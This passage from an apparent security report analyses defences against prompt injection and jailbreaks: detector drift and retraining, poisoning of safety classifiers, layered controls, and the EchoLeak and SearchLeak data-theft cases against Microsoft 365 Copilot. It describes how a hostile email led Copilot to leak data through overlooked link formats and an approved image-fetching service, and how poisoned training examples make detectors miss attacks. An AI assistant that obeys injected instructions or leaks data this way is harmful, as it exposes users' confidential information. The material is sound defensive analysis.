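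OpenAI says the attacker discovered strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports. If OpenAI fixes an attack before anybody uses it, the exposure window is zero, but OpenAI doesn't state in the post how often this happens. It also leaves out the attack success rates before and after the update, the number of legitimate tasks the new agent refused, how much computing the update took, and the time from discovery to release. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-Red compare whole models, so they don't isolate the effect of an update.

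Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). The testing seems to catch more than obvious failures, since its attacker found strategies people had missed. The rest of his objection is harder to answer, because the retrained agent still has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. Testing and retraining can only make successful attacks rarer, and OpenAI hasn't published by how much.

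### How classifiers age

Researchers in other areas of security have measured how classifiers degrade when nobody updates them. Some malware generates long lists of web addresses for contacting its operators, and security software tries to recognise those addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) tested three of these detectors on data from later years than their training data, and all three missed sharply more addresses as the gap widened. Versions trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but deteriorated within a year or two, so yearly retraining brought only short-lived gains.

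Retraining also brought only a modest benefit in a test on financial fraud. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) followed several models over four successive periods. The retrained models scored higher than the fixed model throughout, but they declined too. The fixed model's $F_1$ fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the best retrained model's fell from 0.30 to 0.22.

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test for jailbreaks in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. The dates are partly reconstructed. For about 3,000 of the jailbreaks, the researchers used votes on a website where users shared them to estimate which ones people were using on a given day.

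There seems to be no comparable dated record for injections. *PromptShield* (2025), which introduced an injection detector, acknowledges that the detector's training does not account for such drift and that the detector may get worse without updates. That is plausible, but how quickly it would get worse is unknown.

### What an update achieves

Piet and colleagues then retrained their detector every week. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the detector missed 4.2% of jailbreaks over the whole period without retraining and 0.3% with it. The retraining needed no new human labels, because each week's detector classified the new prompts and the next version trained on those classifications as if they were correct. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise nearly all of this week's.

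In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a detector could adapt to a new jailbreak after a single example. For each of six jailbreak strategies, they had a language model write about 1,000 new attacks that imitated the example on different harmful topics, a step they call proliferation. They then fine-tuned a detector on these attacks and on harmless prompts.

The update cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks using the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 for deliberately altered versions, such as those with misspellings or a different code. Much of the gain came from proliferation, which adds imitations of the original examples to the training data. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time when the detector trained only on repeated copies of the original examples, and about 1.3% of the time when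 it trained with all the imitations.

Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text patterns to block the attacks, much like Google's quick fixes. With one example per strategy, the patterns cut the success rate of the same strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they were much less effective against altered versions. Such patterns therefore look useful in the first days of an attack, but they look like a poor substitute for retraining.

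Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026), in *COPA*, tested repeated updates against prompt injection. They trained a small Llama model on nine types of injection, one at a time, and then tested it on other types. In the hardest test, attacks succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model, 25% against one trained with SecAlign's method, and less than 6% against theirs. The SecAlign model had the same opportunity to adapt, so the difference comes from how the models learned, not just from more recent data.

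The attacks in that test came from search methods that tend to produce odd strings of tokens. Gemini 2.5's training nearly stopped an attack of that kind but did much less against attacks in ordinary language. Sood and colleagues also tested ordinary wording, but with fixed types of attack, so their results don't show how well the updated model would resist someone who keeps rewriting a polite request for the budget.

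### Variants and new families

An update trained on the stranger's email should help against other emails that use the same trick, but it may do little against a new trick. Piet and colleagues tested their weekly-updated detector on two families of machine-generated jailbreaks that weren't in its data. Of the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 10% from one family and 14% from the other, although it had caught 99.7% of the familiar kind.

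A separate monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. It replaced the harmful request in a suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counted how many kinds of harm appeared in a model's answers. Unfamiliar wording mattered less because the monitor tested the text's effect on a model. This method wouldn't transfer directly to injections, because an injected request such as forwarding a document isn't harmful in itself. DataSentinel's hidden key is a closer equivalent, because it tests whether an email diverts a model from its task.

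*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest record of how far each update carries over. It describes a deployed detector that the security company Sangfor sells. An automated system updated the detector six times between April and June 2026, each time to deal with one threat that had been getting through. Three of the threats were new jailbreak techniques, and three were harmful subjects that the detector had not covered. The table gives the detector's $F_1$ on each threat, out of 100.

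| Threat, in order of update | Original detector | Just before the threat's own update | Just after it | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause injury | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
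| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Updates for earlier threats raised the detector's score on a later threat by 3 to 11 points, and the update for that threat then raised it by another 11 to 74. After five updates, the detector still handled mathematical symbols badly, and it improved only after training on them. Retraining worked well here, but mostly by teaching the detector to catch threats that had already got through.

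Some of the researchers work for Sangfor, and the tests come from its customers' traffic. Public attacks using the same three jailbreak techniques gave similar final scores, between 92 and 97, so the gains aren't limited to that traffic. But none of the six threats was an injection hidden in an email or web page.

Automatically flagging unfamiliar text might shorten the wait before retraining. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Llama Guard blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain language, but only 50%, 20% and 12% when they rewrote the requests with three jailbreak methods. Their detector flags unusual inputs and trains on them. It typically reached its best performance on a new attack after two small updates.

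When Ming and colleagues tested that system, its alarm never went off for either kind of misinformation, because the text, like the stranger's email, looked ordinary.

### The work in each update

Ming and colleagues give an unusually detailed breakdown of a single update.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and collect examples | About 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 training examples | About 5 hours |
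| Automated checks and selection | About 3 hours |
| Training on eight H100 processors | About 6 hours |
| Corrective training, needed in two of the six updates | About 8 hours |

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when Sangfor's staff did the work by hand. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went to the staff after the system failed twice. These times are measured from when somebody confirms a threat, so they exclude however long the attack went unnoticed.

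Finding new attacks may be the hardest part to speed up. Sangfor's system needs at least 30 examples of a threat before it starts. It can collect them by looking for clusters of unfamiliar conversations, but a single email to one company would never form a cluster. Developers can also start from attacks already in circulation. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) takes injections found on web pages and, when one fails, has a model revise it using the agent's response.

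Searching for attacks systematically takes a lot of data. *CoER* (2026) prepared 12,705 scenarios for one training run that set an attacker against a defender, and collected 3,995 successful attack conversations as a starting point for the attacker. Neither Google nor OpenAI reports the resources it uses to find attacks in its retraining cycle.

Retraining also requires labels for the new examples. Piet and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive for people to label all incoming prompts, though they give no price. Retraining their detector on its own labels worked well when it had started with a month of human-labelled data, but less well when it had started with a week. At a 0.3% false positive rate, the detector that started with one week caught 97.3% of jailbreaks when retrained weekly and 95.6% when retrained monthly. A detector that was never retrained caught 95.5%, so monthly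 retraining made almost no difference.

Injections are harder to label than jailbreaks. A reader can usually recognise a jailbreak, but an email that seems to come from a stranger might be a genuine request from a colleague's private address.

Retraining a small detector takes little computing. The six hours of training at Sangfor come to 48 processor-hours, and Sood and colleagues ran their experiments on a single processor. Retraining the main model takes far more, but Google and OpenAI publish no figures for their updates. The amount can also grow over time, as when Piet and colleagues retrain on all the data collected so far, which gets larger every week.

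### What an update can break

Each new version needs regression tests, which check that it still does what the old one did. Sangfor's system releases a detector only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one. That rule compares each version only with the one before it, so a detector could lose four points on the same threat several times in a row and still pass. Nothing like this happened in the six updates. Ming and colleagues don't report the cost of these tests separately from that of the rest of the cycle.

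The tests are needed partly because a neural network's performance on earlier tasks can collapse when it trains only on new data. Researchers first reported this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) explains that a model must preserve enough of what it has learned to recognise old attacks, but not so much that it can't adapt to new ones. A detector trained only on this month's injections might therefore let last year's through again.

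A common remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. Sood and colleagues choose the old examples that the model handles worst. Using the same notation as for SecAlign, where $y_w$ is the safe answer and $y_l$ the hijacked one, they compute a margin for each stored example:

$$m = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x).$$

A low margin means the model barely prefers the safe answer, or prefers the hijacked one. The chance of replaying an example is proportional to $e^{-m/\eta}$, where $m$ is the margin and $\eta$ is a constant. With $\eta = 1$, an example with a margin of 1 is replayed about seven times as often as one with a margin of 3.

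They measured forgetting by comparing how well the model blocked each attack type just after learning it with how well it blocked that type at the end of the sequence. Their method did about 12 percentage points better on this measure than the best alternative. Sangfor's system avoids forgetting more simply, by training each version from scratch on all the examples it has kept.

Updates can also weaken a model's resistance to deliberate evasion, which ordinary regression tests don't cover. *REPLICANT* (2026) studied malware detectors over three years and found that their ability to keep up with new malware was largely separate from their ability to resist evasion. Evasion succeeded 0.6% of the time against detectors trained to resist it. Adding regular updates on new malware improved ordinary detection but raised that rate to 19.4%. The paper's method kept both benefits by renewing the training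 against evasion with each update. A developer who retrains on recent injections may also need to repeat the adaptive testing.

Updating a defence can raise or lower its rate of false alarms. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, every method of adapting made the system refuse more harmless prompts, though they judged the increase acceptable. Sangfor's update for role-play cut the share of harmless prompts flagged from 67% to under 2%. About half of its new training examples were harmless, including some that closely resembled attacks. When Li and Liu added attack formats to InjecGuard without such examples, false alarms rose.

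Each retrained detector may also need a new threshold, because a score of 0.7 from the new version may not mean the same thing as before. Peng and colleagues recalibrated theirs to keep the refusal rate the same. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that detectors need consistent retraining and an extremely low false positive rate. A company would have to check that rate on its own mail after every update, and none of these studies measured how much work that takes.

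### Poisoned examples and the vendor's timetable

When a system learns from attacks, attackers can influence what it learns. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested this on the method from Peng and colleagues, which they say Anthropic has adopted in its safeguards. By poisoning 1% of the training data, they made the detector flag up to 100% of a chosen type of harmless request. In other tests, they made it miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a particular feature.

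Collecting more clean data may not protect a model against poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly depends on the size of the training set. The paper also mentions outside contractors who supply training data as a possible source of these examples.

Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each update for this reason, which takes staff time and leaves systems exposed for longer. Piet and colleagues removed people from the cycle after the first month, but they assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to evade it. Their result therefore doesn't show that automatic labelling would be safe against someone who wants to corrupt it.

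A company that rents its assistant from a vendor can block an attacker's address itself, but it has to wait for the vendor to retrain the model. Piet and colleagues say the safety training of deployed models is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, which is why they prefer to update a separate detector. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published how long a fix typically takes after an attack is discovered.

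### What a shorter exposure window is worth

A simple model shows what a faster cycle could achieve. Suppose attackers introduce $f$ new families of attack each month and make $a$ attempts a day with each family for $D$ days. A fraction $p_0$ of attempts succeed during the exposure window of $T$ days, and a fraction $p_1$ succeed after the update. The number of successes from each month's new families is

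$$N = f \times a \times \big(p_0 T + p_1 (D - T)\big).$$

If this continues long enough, $N$ is also the number of successes in a typical month. The values below are invented: two new families a month, 50 attempts a day with each, success rates of 40% before the update and 2% after it, and 90 days of use.

| Exposure window | Successes before the update | Successes after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
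| 10 days | 400 | 160 | 560 |
| 5 days | 200 | 170 | 370 |
| 1 day | 40 | 178 | 218 |
| None | 0 | 180 | 180 |

Without any update, 3,600 attacks would succeed, so even a slow cycle prevents most of them. Each day cut from the window prevents another 38. But even an immediate update would leave 180, because it doesn't stop every attack.

With a ten-day window, a company gains more from shortening the window than from improving the update. Halving the window reduces the total from 560 to 370, while halving $p_1$ reduces it only to 480. With a one-day window, improving the update helps more. Halving $p_1$ would reduce the total from 218 to 129, while halving the window would reduce it only to 199.

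Google's quick fixes are partial updates. If a text pattern cut the success rate to 10% after one day, and retraining cut it to 2% after ten, the total would be 290 instead of 560. Finding attacks before anyone uses them also shortens the window. If OpenAI's attacker found half of all new families in advance and the rest took ten days to fix, the average window would be five days.

The assumed fall from 40% to 2% is a factor of 20, which lies between the factors of 15 and 240 that Peng and colleagues measured for jailbreaks. A 40% success rate is too high for the average injection on the web. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections from real pages succeeded in 4.2% of trials on small models and in about 1% or less on larger and commercial ones. If both assumed success rates were a tenth as high, all the totals would be too. However, a company has most reason to fear attackers who have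 tested an injection in advance, and they could plausibly reach 40%.

### When attackers respond to updates

In the model, attackers are assumed not to respond to the defender's changes. If cutting the window from ten days to five led them to introduce three families a month instead of two, the total would be 555, and the faster cycle would have gained almost nothing.

Attackers might instead keep the same families and reword each attack until it got past the update. If this raised $p_1$ to 20%, attacks would succeed 2,000 times with a ten-day window and 1,820 times with a one-day window. Updating faster would then make little difference, because most successes would come after the update. Adaptive attacks had high success rates in earlier tests, so this is a serious possibility for any update that teaches a detector one wording.

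Retraining works best when updates block whole families of attacks, so that rewording an attack no longer helps. If attackers abandon a family as soon as the update arrives, they would get 200 successes from it when the update takes ten days, but only 20 when it takes one. To match the earlier total, they would need 20 new families a month instead of two. Sangfor's automated system could produce 20 updates in about 320 hours, with 40 hours of staff time. Doing the same work by hand would take 800 to 1,800 hours.

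Whether this favours the defender depends on how much it costs to find a new family of injections. Shi and colleagues' injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost under $10, far less than two hours of an analyst's time. But that injection might belong to a family that an update already covers, and new families are presumably harder to find. The defender can also spread the cost of an update over every customer, though an attacker can spread costs too by selling or sharing a technique.

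*CoDeL* (2026) offers some evidence that defenders can improve faster than attackers. It trained an attacking model and a defending model against each other for ten rounds, and the attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2%. When only the attacker learned, the rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2%. When the defender trained against a fixed set of attacks, it improved little after three rounds, so a company can't keep strengthening its defences by training on an old set of attacks.

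Both sides in that experiment had the same number of rounds, but a real attacker can wait or use a stronger model. Attackers can also gain an advantage without retraining. *CLaaS* (2026) explains that a list of past successes makes an attacking model's next attempts more effective, but that showing a defending model past attacks helps it less and less, because new scenarios combine rules in new ways. The defender may therefore have to retrain to improve.

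As with spam filters, a tenfold rise in cost would deter the stranger less than attackers who depend on volume, because the stranger may be willing to pay for several new ideas. Peng and colleagues accept this limit for jailbreaks. They think rapid response works best when each successful attack does little harm, and may be inadequate when a single one can do serious damage.

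## How detection and prevention fail, and what combining them is worth

Detectors, hardened models and deterministic controls fail in different ways. The damage from a successful injection depends mostly on what the software lets the model do.

| | Detector | Hardened model | Deterministic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Catches most attacks and flags few harmless items | Ignores most injected instructions and still finishes the user's task | Blocks every action that its policy forbids |
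| Assumptions | New attacks resemble the training data, and nobody has revised them against the detector | Training carries over to new wording, tools and attackers | The policy and labels are correct, and every route passes through the check |
| Usual failure | Misses an email that looks ordinary, or flags a harmless one | Obeys some wordings and resists others | Permits too much, overlooks a route, or blocks legitimate work |
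| Who notices | Users notice false alarms, but often nobody notices a miss | Often nobody, if the summary looks normal | Users notice blocked work, but a gap can stay hidden until someone looks for it |
| Cost of one failure | Whatever the other defences let through | Whatever the assistant's permissions allow | Whatever fits through the gap, for every attacker who finds it |
| Time to repair | Possibly hours for a text pattern, and about a day for Sangfor's retraining | Unpublished for Google and OpenAI | Often a quick change of settings once someone finds the fault, but five months for EchoLeak |

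If the detector misses the stranger's email and the model sends the budget, the employee may still get a normal summary, and other security software may not notice the theft. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) describes how researchers took personal details from a user's chat history without triggering the security software on the user's computer. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration against ChatGPT's research mode, the stolen data left from ChatGPT's servers, so a company's own monitoring could have missed it, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

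False alarms are easy to notice, but they interrupt work. In the earlier example with 100 attacks per million items, fewer than one alarm in a hundred was real. An employee who has released 99 harmless emails from quarantine has little reason to examine the next one carefully.

Nobody can list in advance the wordings that will fool a hardened model. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted the attacks in most of the scenarios in Gray Swan's contest but failed in the rest, and a company can't easily tell which of those scenarios its own assistant would resemble.

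A faulty control is easier to diagnose than a faulty detector. If the mail software lets the budget out, someone can read the rule, find the recipient it should have excluded and correct it. Until then, anyone who knows about the gap can exploit it every time, whereas even a weak detector stops some attempts. Rules about single actions can also miss harm caused by a combination of actions. In three demonstrations in TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, deceived agents used only their approved tools and permissions, and nothing raised an alert.

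### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. An outsider could exploit the flaw by sending an employee one email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve that email, Copilot's answer would leak confidential data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything.

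Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5. Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so EchoLeak shows only what could have happened in a widely used product.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public documents. It got past four layers.

| Layer | Kind of defence | Why it failed |
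|---|---|---|
| Injection detector | Learned | The email read like ordinary instructions to the employee |
| Copilot's model | Learned | It followed those instructions, and didn't mention the email in its answer |
| Filter for outside links | Fixed rule | It recognised one way of writing a link and missed another |
| List of sites from which the browser may load images | Fixed rule | It included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses |

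Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, the account from Aim's own research team, says emails like the one used in EchoLeak are inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect because a person could plausibly be the intended reader. Ravia also says that good collections of real injections are scarce, so Microsoft had little data to train a detector on. Aim has a commercial interest here because it sells defences against such attacks, but OpenAI made much the same point about the restructuring email.

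Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said that Microsoft had tried to block the attack at several points and failed because AI is so unpredictable and gives attackers so many ways in (Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). That explains the first two failures better than the last two, which were ordinary software faults. The link filter missed some links. The list of approved sites blocked images from the attacker's own site, but one approved service could be used to get around it.

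Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found further problems in May and then finished the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Gruss told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw like this, and that the fix took that long partly because Microsoft needed time to involve the right teams and explain the problem to them. Changing a faulty rule may take only minutes once someone has worked out which rules are faulty and who is responsible for them.

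Microsoft didn't tell Fortune what it had changed, but according to Reddy and Gujral, it began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content. It also reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. Both are changes to fixed rules, which suggests that Microsoft didn't rely on a better detector to fix the vulnerability.

Reddy and Gujral also considered, without running experiments, which defences should have stopped the automatic leak. They chose strict limits on where the browser can connect, and human approval before Copilot uses outside content. They didn't expect labels on untrusted text to be enough. They contradict themselves about keeping outside emails out of answers on internal projects. They write that this would have defeated EchoLeak by design, but mark it as a failure in their table. The written claim seems right, because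 an email that never reaches the model can't influence it.

### A similar gap a year later

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time after a single click on a link. Copilot had a safeguard that turned images in its answers into harmless text, but the browser could load an image before the safeguard acted. The list of approved sites again included a Microsoft service that would fetch other addresses. Varonis says each weakness might have seemed manageable alone. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too.

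Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw, it fixes the reported case and looks for variants. Even so, the last step of SearchLeak closely resembled the last step of EchoLeak, and outsiders found both. Willison's point that correcting a mistake restores full protection is true of each mistake, but a product as large as Copilot can contain many.

EchoLeak's exfiltration route was already familiar in 2025. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. A list of known exfiltration routes is still useful because a developer can check each new feature against it, but there's no comparable list of every wording that might fool a model.

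### When two layers miss the same attack

A company with both a detector and a hardened model might multiply their failure rates to estimate how many attacks get through. Write $M$ for the event that the detector misses an attack and $O$ for the event that the model would obey it. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(M) \times P(O \mid M),$$

where $P(O \mid M)$ is the share of missed attacks that the model obeys. Vendors usually publish the share of all attacks that the model obeys, $P(O)$, which may be quite different.

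Suppose that out of 1,000 attacks, the detector misses 100 (10%) and the model would obey 50 (5%). If the two failures are independent, the model obeys 5% of the missed attacks, so 5 attacks (0.5%) succeed. If it obeys 40% of the missed attacks, 40 (4%) succeed. The published rates for the detector and the model would be the same in both cases.

| Out of 1,000 attacks | Independent failures | Coinciding failures |
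|---|---|---|
| Detector misses | 100 | 100 |
| Model would obey | 50 | 50 |
| Detector misses and model obeys | 5 | 40 |
| Detector catches, though model would have obeyed | 45 | 10 |

In the first case, the detector stops 45 of the 50 attacks that would have fooled the model. In the second, it stops only 10, with the same running costs and the same false alarms. If the detector missed all 50, it would add no protection.

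Detection and prevention could easily fail on the same email. If an email looks like normal office business, the detector is less likely to flag it and the model is more likely to follow its instructions. This is apparently how EchoLeak's email got past both layers. But one email isn't enough to estimate how often both fail together, and the 40% above is an invented figure.

The available measurements suggest a weaker link between evading a detector and fooling the model. The attacks that Biswas's detectors missed generally worked on undefended models about as often as the ones they caught, so the two failures were close to independent. Hardening a model might strengthen the link. If it mostly teaches the model to resist blatant attacks, which detectors also catch, the attacks that still fool the model will tend to be the ones that detectors miss.

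Anthropic's browser results are consistent with a small effect of this kind. Its newer safeguards let through about 14% of the attacks that would have beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 18% of those that would have beaten the more robust Opus 4.5, a difference that could easily be noise.

Meta's results with two detectors allow a similar calculation. PromptGuard 2 alone cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 7.5%, and AlignmentCheck alone cut it to 2.9%. If the detectors failed independently, running both would have cut it to about 1.2%, but the actual rate was 1.75%. PromptGuard 2 examines the incoming text and AlignmentCheck examines the agent's actions, so two detectors that examined the same text might miss more of the same attacks.

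None of this applies to an attacker who revises an injection against both layers at once, because the attacker is then searching for text that beats both. In Nasr and colleagues' adaptive tests, PromptGuard hardly lowered the attacks' success rate. A company could check its layers by running the same attacks through both and counting how many fall into each row of the table, but good results might not hold once an attacker adapts.

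### The assistant with and without permission to send

Fixed rules can prevent a leak even when an email fools the assistant. Suppose the company receives 1,000 hostile emails and 40 of them fool the assistant. If the assistant can send documents outside the company, 40 copies of the budget leak. A rule in the mail software that blocks outside sending would stop all 40 copies from leaving by that route.

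The expected loss is the number of attacks times the chance of success times the cost of each success. Assume, purely for illustration, that a leaked budget costs $100,000, and that a deception without a leak costs $1,000 to investigate and clean up.

| | 40 of 1,000 attacks fool the model | 5 of 1,000 attacks fool the model |
|---|---|---|
| May send outside | $4,000,000 | $500,000 |
| May not send outside | $40,000 | $5,000 |

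The rule alone saves $3,960,000, slightly more than an eightfold improvement in the learned defences would save without it. Once the rule is in place, that improvement saves another $35,000. The improvement may still be worth having, but a company that has bought several detectors without changing the sending permission has probably spent its money in the wrong order.

The rule also makes more work for the employee, who now has to email the auditor personally or get the auditor added to a list of approved recipients. Each addition makes the rule less strict.

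EchoLeak shows how easily a company could overestimate such a rule. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own either, but the data left when the browser loaded an image. So a company whose rule covers only the mail function may still be in the expensive row of the table. The rule has to cover links, images and every other way of contacting the outside.

A Sophos practitioner points out in SC Media that a sandboxed agent with access to both secrets and the internet can still leak the secrets. The practitioner suggests having a separate program hold the passwords and make a few fixed kinds of request on the agent's behalf. The agent then can't change where a request goes, though it can still choose among the requests the program offers.

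### What the guidance recommends

The way the layers fit together is clearest in Microsoft's division of defences into probabilistic and deterministic. Only a deterministic defence can guarantee that a particular attack won't succeed, so Microsoft prefers deterministic defences where possible and uses probabilistic ones elsewhere. One deterministic defence is for a company to label its budget as confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from summarising it.

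Deterministic defences guarantee protection only against particular attacks. A rule that blocks one kind of link may not block another kind, which is how a product with these defences could still have a flaw like EchoLeak.

Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to assume that some injections will succeed. It recommends combining prevention and detection, giving agents privileges only while they need them, and blocking risky sequences of tool calls. Blocking sequences at least addresses attacks whose individual steps look harmless. The guidance acknowledges that extra layers add delays, complexity and false alarms, but it gives no figures, so it offers little help in deciding whether another layer is worthwhile.

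The US standards agency NIST is adapting its security catalogue, SP 800-53, for AI. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes planned supplements for several uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. NIST also asked the public whether agents need separate guidance. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that NIST received more than 80 substantive comments in March 2026, and that their main message was to extend the current framework rather than build a new one.

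EchoLeak gives that view some support. Reddy and Gujral matched every step of the attack to controls already in the catalogue, such as least privilege and limits on information flow. But Microsoft's engineers couldn't have learned from a general instruction to limit information flow that one approved service could fetch other addresses, so they needed to test for that.

OWASP, which publishes widely used security advice, ranked prompt injection first in its August 2026 list of risks for language-model applications. Practitioners' opinions made up 75% of the ranking and incident records the other 25%. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* lists the recommended mitigations as separating inputs, giving tools the least privilege they need, and requiring human approval for consequential actions. Superblocks sells software to companies, as do several of the other firms that comment on the list.

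Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation lowers the probability of injection but none reduces it to zero. That fairly describes detectors and hardening. It is less relevant to permissions, which can prevent a leak even when the model is just as likely to be deceived.

Specialists from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, rank the layers by importance in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They consider it most important to refuse any tool call that a policy doesn't explicitly allow, because this still works when an injection has fooled the model. They also want the company's ordinary access system to filter data before the model receives it. This prevents an assistant from revealing a secret budget document, whereas one that has the document and is only told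 in its prompt to keep it secret might reveal it after enough persuasion.

### What a detector adds to good controls

Even if the mail software already blocks the budget from leaving, one reason to pay for a detector is that a rule can stop an action without showing what caused it. The software might record only that the assistant tried to send a file. A detector's alert could identify the stranger's email as the likely cause, and the security team could then check whether colleagues received the same one. Microsoft passes alerts from Prompt Shields to security staff, who can compare them with signs of other attacks.

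The rule can help the detector in return. If an employee asks for a summary and the assistant tries to send a budget, it has probably read an injection. Such attempts should be much rarer than suspicious-looking emails, so a blocked action may be a better alarm than a detector's score and could point staff to an email the detector missed.

Alarms based on unusual behaviour take longer to set up. The guidance from Amazon and SANS calls for at least 30 days of normal activity before tuning them, starting with the highest-risk agents. Help Net Security notes that those agents keep running in the meantime, so something else has to contain them. The guidance also recommends software that suspends an agent when it crosses a set limit, without waiting for human confirmation.

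Detectors can also help with triage. The software might hold back a high-scoring email and ask the employee about it, or require confirmation for any action the assistant takes after reading it. The employee could then focus on fewer questions. Using low scores to skip confirmation for dangerous actions would be unwise, though, because the attacks that Biswas's detectors missed scored close to zero. The Amazon and SANS specialists want a person to approve high-impact actions whatever the score.

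The strongest reason to keep a detector is that some harms involve no forbidden action. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons by 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. A fixed rule could stop a link from changing the assistant's memory, but no permission setting can distinguish an honest recommendation from a biased one.

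The same is true of a summary that falsely reports that the auditors approved the budget. Only a detector, a hardened model or the employee could catch it, and the detectors that Biswas tested missed most innocent-looking instructions. The employee should therefore open the original email or call the auditors before acting on the reported approval.
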